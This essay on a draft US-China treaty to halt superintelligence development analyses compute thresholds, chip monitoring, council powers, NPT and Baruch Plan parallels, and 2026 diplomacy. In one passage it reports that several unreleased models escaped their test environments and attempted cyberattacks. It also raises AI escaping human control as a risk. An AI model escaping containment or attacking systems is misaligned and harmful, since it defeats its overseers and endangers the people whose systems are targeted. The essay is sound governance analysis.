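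Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to go into a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the training limits. Working with 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed, 16 H100s do

16 × 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second.

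They would need a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. An unmonitored owner could therefore do small training runs, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would cross the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in less than three hours. Occasional inspections would be useless against such a short breakout time, so the draft requires continuous on-site monitoring. If no method could establish what the chips were doing, they would have to be switched off. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips instead, which might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but they wanted to keep the benefits of existing AI.

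Governments would also have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate clusters of 10,000 H100s from their size and power use, but that clusters of fewer than 100 would be difficult to find. They propose monitoring the largest clusters from the first day and allowing two years to find the smallest.

The draft goes further than the NPT by restricting research, including work on more efficient training and better AI chips, because such progress would make smaller clusters dangerous. Article IV of the NPT, by contrast, expressly protects research. Under the draft, officials would interview AI scientists and place auditors in some organisations to check that nobody was doing banned work.

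The draft's assumption that existing models were safe to run is now out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models could do little to advance superintelligence, but they warned that an agreement would also have to control inference if models became dangerous to run. A year later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A draft written today would probably need limits on inference, which are much harder to police.

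### Who would be in charge

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an earlier version of the same plan. It has the same training limits, and both versions deny AI chips to countries that stay out. They differ mainly in how they distribute power:

| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
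| Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, who may admit others |
| Most decisions | Majority vote | Unanimous |
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | A majority can order it | Both the United States and China must agree |
| Main inspectors | A new international agency | The two governments, helped by a technical body |
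| Details of declared training runs | The agency keeps them unless it finds a violation | The technical body shares them with both governments |

The earlier draft gives the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states permanent seats but no veto. China would have one vote in fifteen, and eight other members could send inspectors to a site in China. The later draft lets China and the United States each veto inspections on its own territory.

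### Arms control for two countries, the NPT for the rest

The November draft works between the United States and China like a late Cold War arms-control treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and the START treaties, which limited long-range missiles and warheads. Both sides accept the same limits, and each checks the other with its own inspectors, satellites and spies. Under the draft, neither has the status the NPT gives weapon states, because neither keeps the right to develop what others renounce. Scher and colleagues explain that their agreement is meant to prevent a threat from arising, whereas the NPT contains one that already exists.

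Third countries would get terms much closer to the NPT's. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips. Sales between members would normally be approved and sales to non-members refused, which resembles the export condition in Article III of the NPT. In return for joining, a country could keep and use its chips under inspection. In a later post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that members should get time on shared computing clusters and that richer members should give poorer ones technical help. The team would also ban imports of AI services from non-members.

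Like the NPT, the draft doesn't oblige anyone to sell. It includes a presumption that the technical body will approve chip sales between members, but an American company could still decline to sell, and the text doesn't clearly override a national export ban. This gap is important for China because the most valuable thing it could gain from membership is an end to American chip controls, which the draft doesn't promise.

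The draft is much harsher than the NPT on countries that stay out or leave. If any state, including one that never signed, appeared to be building superintelligence, any member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The other members promise not to retaliate.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. This would stop a state from collecting chips as a member and then leaving with them. The rule might work against a small country, but nobody could enforce it against the United States or China short of a war. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries could install switches in each other's clusters to shut them down permanently, but they leave this out of the draft.

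### China as a restrained party

The simplest role for China would be the one most states have in the NPT. China would accept limits and inspections while the United States kept its lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein expect China to refuse this permanent second place. They wrote in October 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development and several unreleased models had escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

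Export controls are the obvious way for the United States to carry out the proposed threat of throttling. But the United States has been loosening its chip controls and China has been turning chips away, so the threat is less frightening than it would have been in 2023.

How much either side would lose by slowing down depends on how close China's AI is to America's. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread China's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, though it was well behind. Scher and colleagues were more concerned, estimating in 2025 that an American pause would give the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up. Both views could be right, since catching up with a rival that has stopped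 is easier than overtaking it. But if Vagle is right, a freeze suits the United States better, because it would preserve a large lead.

China may care less about that lead than Americans assume. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are building everything from chips to applications for that purpose. Chan said they are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks. A government with these aims might not mind a ban on superintelligence, but it would still object to a deal that left its companies dependent on American chips.

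### China as a recognized "AI-weapon state"

The NPT gave China a different role, that of a recognized weapon state. Copying this for AI would require a substitute for the nuclear explosion that qualified a state in 1967. The nearest equivalent might be a training run above a certain size, but companies rarely publish how much computation they used. The result could also be absurd. In 2023 a government research institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that took

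6 × 1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

If the cut-off were 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the United Arab Emirates would have qualified as an AI-weapon state, using American chips that the institute rented from Amazon. A nuclear test shows that a state has the bomb, but a state whose company once rented enough chips may be unable to do so again.

A test of capability would avoid this, but a government could make its model look weaker or keep its best one secret. Everyone can at least see when a model is released to the public. However, a country could download another country's model, train it a little further and release it under a new name.

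Scher and colleagues don't need a test, because they name the two countries that will run the council and let them decide who joins. The earlier draft borrows the Security Council's list. Either method is easier than measuring AI, but choosing who governs doesn't give anyone permission to keep building more powerful models. People who think a single superintelligence could kill everyone have no reason to recognise any state's right to build one. Recognising such a right makes more sense to those who fear the spread of powerful AI more than its existence, which is the view behind NPT+.

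### China as an equal, and the Baruch Plan

As joint leader, China would accept the same limits as the United States. The United States made the Soviet Union a similar offer in the Baruch Plan of 1946, when the Americans had fewer than a dozen atomic bombs and the Soviets had none.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's envoy, presented the plan to the United Nations that June. The proposed international authority would control everything from uranium mines upwards. Once it was working, the United States would destroy its bombs. A state that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

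Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and work out the controls afterwards. The Soviets also refused to give up the veto, when most UN members sided with the United States. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had no chance without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

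The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviets to stop work on a bomb at once, while letting the Americans keep their bombs until later and permanently retain the knowledge of how to make them. The November draft avoids the worst of this imbalance because both countries would stop large training runs on the same day. China would also get the veto that Baruch refused to give the Soviets. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

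But rules that apply equally to both countries can preserve the American lead. The United States would keep its existing models, which are better than China's. The research restrictions would cover advances in chip manufacturing, and it is unclear from the text whether a Chinese factory that was merely catching up with TSMC would be breaking them. New chipmaking machines could be sold only if both governments agreed. China could use that rule to keep ASML's machines from American factories, but China needs the machines more than those factories do.

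Taiwan makes this harder still, because it produces most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and they propose something similar for chips. China has tolerated the nuclear arrangement for decades, but it might be less accommodating about chip factories that both the Chinese and US economies depend on.

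The veto over inspections would make the draft acceptable to China, but it also weakens the draft. If American spies found what looked like a secret data centre in Sichuan, inspectors could go there only with China's consent. Scher and colleagues rely on other protections, including American and Chinese staff at every declared site and asylum for people who report cheating. The Americans could also take a refusal as some evidence of cheating. They could then accept the doubt, leave the agreement or use force against a nuclear power.

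The earlier draft would use majority votes to remove the veto over inspections, as Baruch wanted to remove it over punishments. That favoured the United States in 1946 but might not today, since 105 countries voted for China's 2024 resolution on peaceful uses of technology. An American president could easily imagine being outvoted.

### Would either side keep the deal?

If Boudreaux and colleagues are right that the NPT depended on mutual vulnerability, that would also help explain why the Baruch Plan failed in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes a related argument from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962: nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced nothing of substance before the crisis, but within nine months of it the two had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. China's leaders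 have had no such scare. The claim about the earlier talks is a little overstated, because both superpowers joined the IAEA in 1957 and paused their nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, but their first treaty limits on testing did come after the crisis.

If agreement requires mutual vulnerability like that of the nuclear superpowers, the AI drafts face a serious problem. The superpowers became vulnerable by building the weapons, but Scher and colleagues want an agreement before anyone builds superintelligence, and think there may be nobody left to negotiate afterwards. They would answer that both countries are already vulnerable, because a superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten its owner as much as its owner's rival. Leaders would have to believe this based on arguments and small incidents, without an event like Hiroshima as evidence.

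Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that restraint by both sides is already the rational choice for each. A simplified calculation, which is not theirs, shows how much turns on beliefs about the danger. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 0 to a state, that winning the race is worth V, and that a catastrophe would cost it L. Racing leads to catastrophe with probability p. If its rival is holding back, a state gains by cheating when

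(1 − p)V > pL.

With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile unless the catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. With a 1 percent risk, it would have to be more than 99 times as bad. A leader who believes that extinction is a real possibility would keep the agreement, while one who thinks the danger is exaggerated would be tempted to cheat, and the other side would have to guess which kind of leader it was dealing with. If the rival is already racing, the state faces much of the danger anyway and has less reason to hold back. So even if both governments preferred restraint, each would need evidence that the other was complying.

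The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that a deal to slow frontier AI would need mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. That is a fair description of Cold War arms control, but Chinese officials may not find the precedent attractive. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling someone at a meeting in Beijing that the superpowers took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear co-ordination. The other person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark doesn't establish Chinese policy, but Chinese officials have probably considered the same point.

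### What the two governments have said

Official talks are far from producing any limit on AI training. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that a human, not an AI, would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the agreement sensible but not a template for harder ones, because it did not constrain how China develops AI.

AI came up again when President Trump met President Xi in May 2026. According to Townhall, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said two risks needed the leaders' attention: the use of AI as a weapon and AI that escapes control.

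Xi visited Washington that September, and on the 25th the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' versions, which match almost word for word and commit the two countries to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese call it the "AI Dialogue". "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the two governments have agreed to discuss the kind of system that worries Scher and colleagues.

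Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises. Three days after the announcement, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported a warm Chinese response.

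They met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account repeated the point about human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

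Scher and colleagues describe a possible route to their proposed agreement, and the talks have covered a small part of it. The early steps, which come before any limits, include a joint promise not to start AI cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, secure communication lines between officials, yearly confidential reports on powerful systems, and advance notice of very large training runs. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a communication line for incidents but had announced nothing about sharing information on training runs.

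The two countries might struggle to carry out anything more ambitious. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* finds that neither has a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI. The nuclear negotiators of the 1960s, by contrast, knew which officials on the other side were in charge of the weapons. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 began a classified evaluation process, but companies take part voluntarily. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and the armed forces have a claim to authority over AI.

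China's UN resolutions on peaceful uses fit poorly with the role it would have in the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. As joint leader, China would have to help deny chips to any developing country that refused to join. It made a similar change in its policy on nuclear exports, but this time it would be giving up its role as the defender of countries subject to export controls.

### What other countries would object to

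Countries outside the two-member council would have very little say. The United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves, and other members could only make recommendations. An amendment to the NPT, by contrast, binds only the parties that ratify it. The earlier draft would at least let every member vote on the budget and the ten elected seats.

Ordinary research would also need the two powers' permission. At the rental price assumed earlier, a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP costs less than $20,000. For a slightly larger run, a university in Brazil or a start-up in France would have to show its code and data to inspectors and wait for approval from American and Chinese officials, and either side could refuse. Both governments would also receive information about the project, which a company with American or Chinese rivals might reasonably dislike.

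The agreement's limits are the same for every country, but those that had already trained powerful models could keep using them, while the rest could no longer train their own. The date the agreement took effect would work like the NPT's 1967 cut-off. Each year of delay increases the leaders' advantage, because the models they would keep are getting better.

The MIRI team expects smaller countries to hesitate for a more practical reason. Helping to pay for monitoring would take a larger share of their economies, and few have much of an intelligence service to build on. The team wants the large economies to pay for most of the early work. That might settle concerns about cost, but it will not persuade a government that objects to American and Chinese inspectors.

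The countries that supply the chip industry have a different complaint and more leverage. The council could cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year, and no one could buy a new ASML machine without its approval. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would bear much of the cost. The agreement cannot work without them, so they could demand seats on the council, or at least compensation. Scher and colleagues leave room to admit states with such leverage.

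The permission to use force would probably be the hardest part to accept. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and the air strikes of June 2025 as precedents. The MIRI team offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with states that seek dangerous technology. But North Korea has nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and the attacks on Iran gave members of its parliament an argument for leaving the NPT. India, for example, stayed out of the NPT because it would not accept a lower status than China's, and this treaty would let China bomb India's data centres for not joining.
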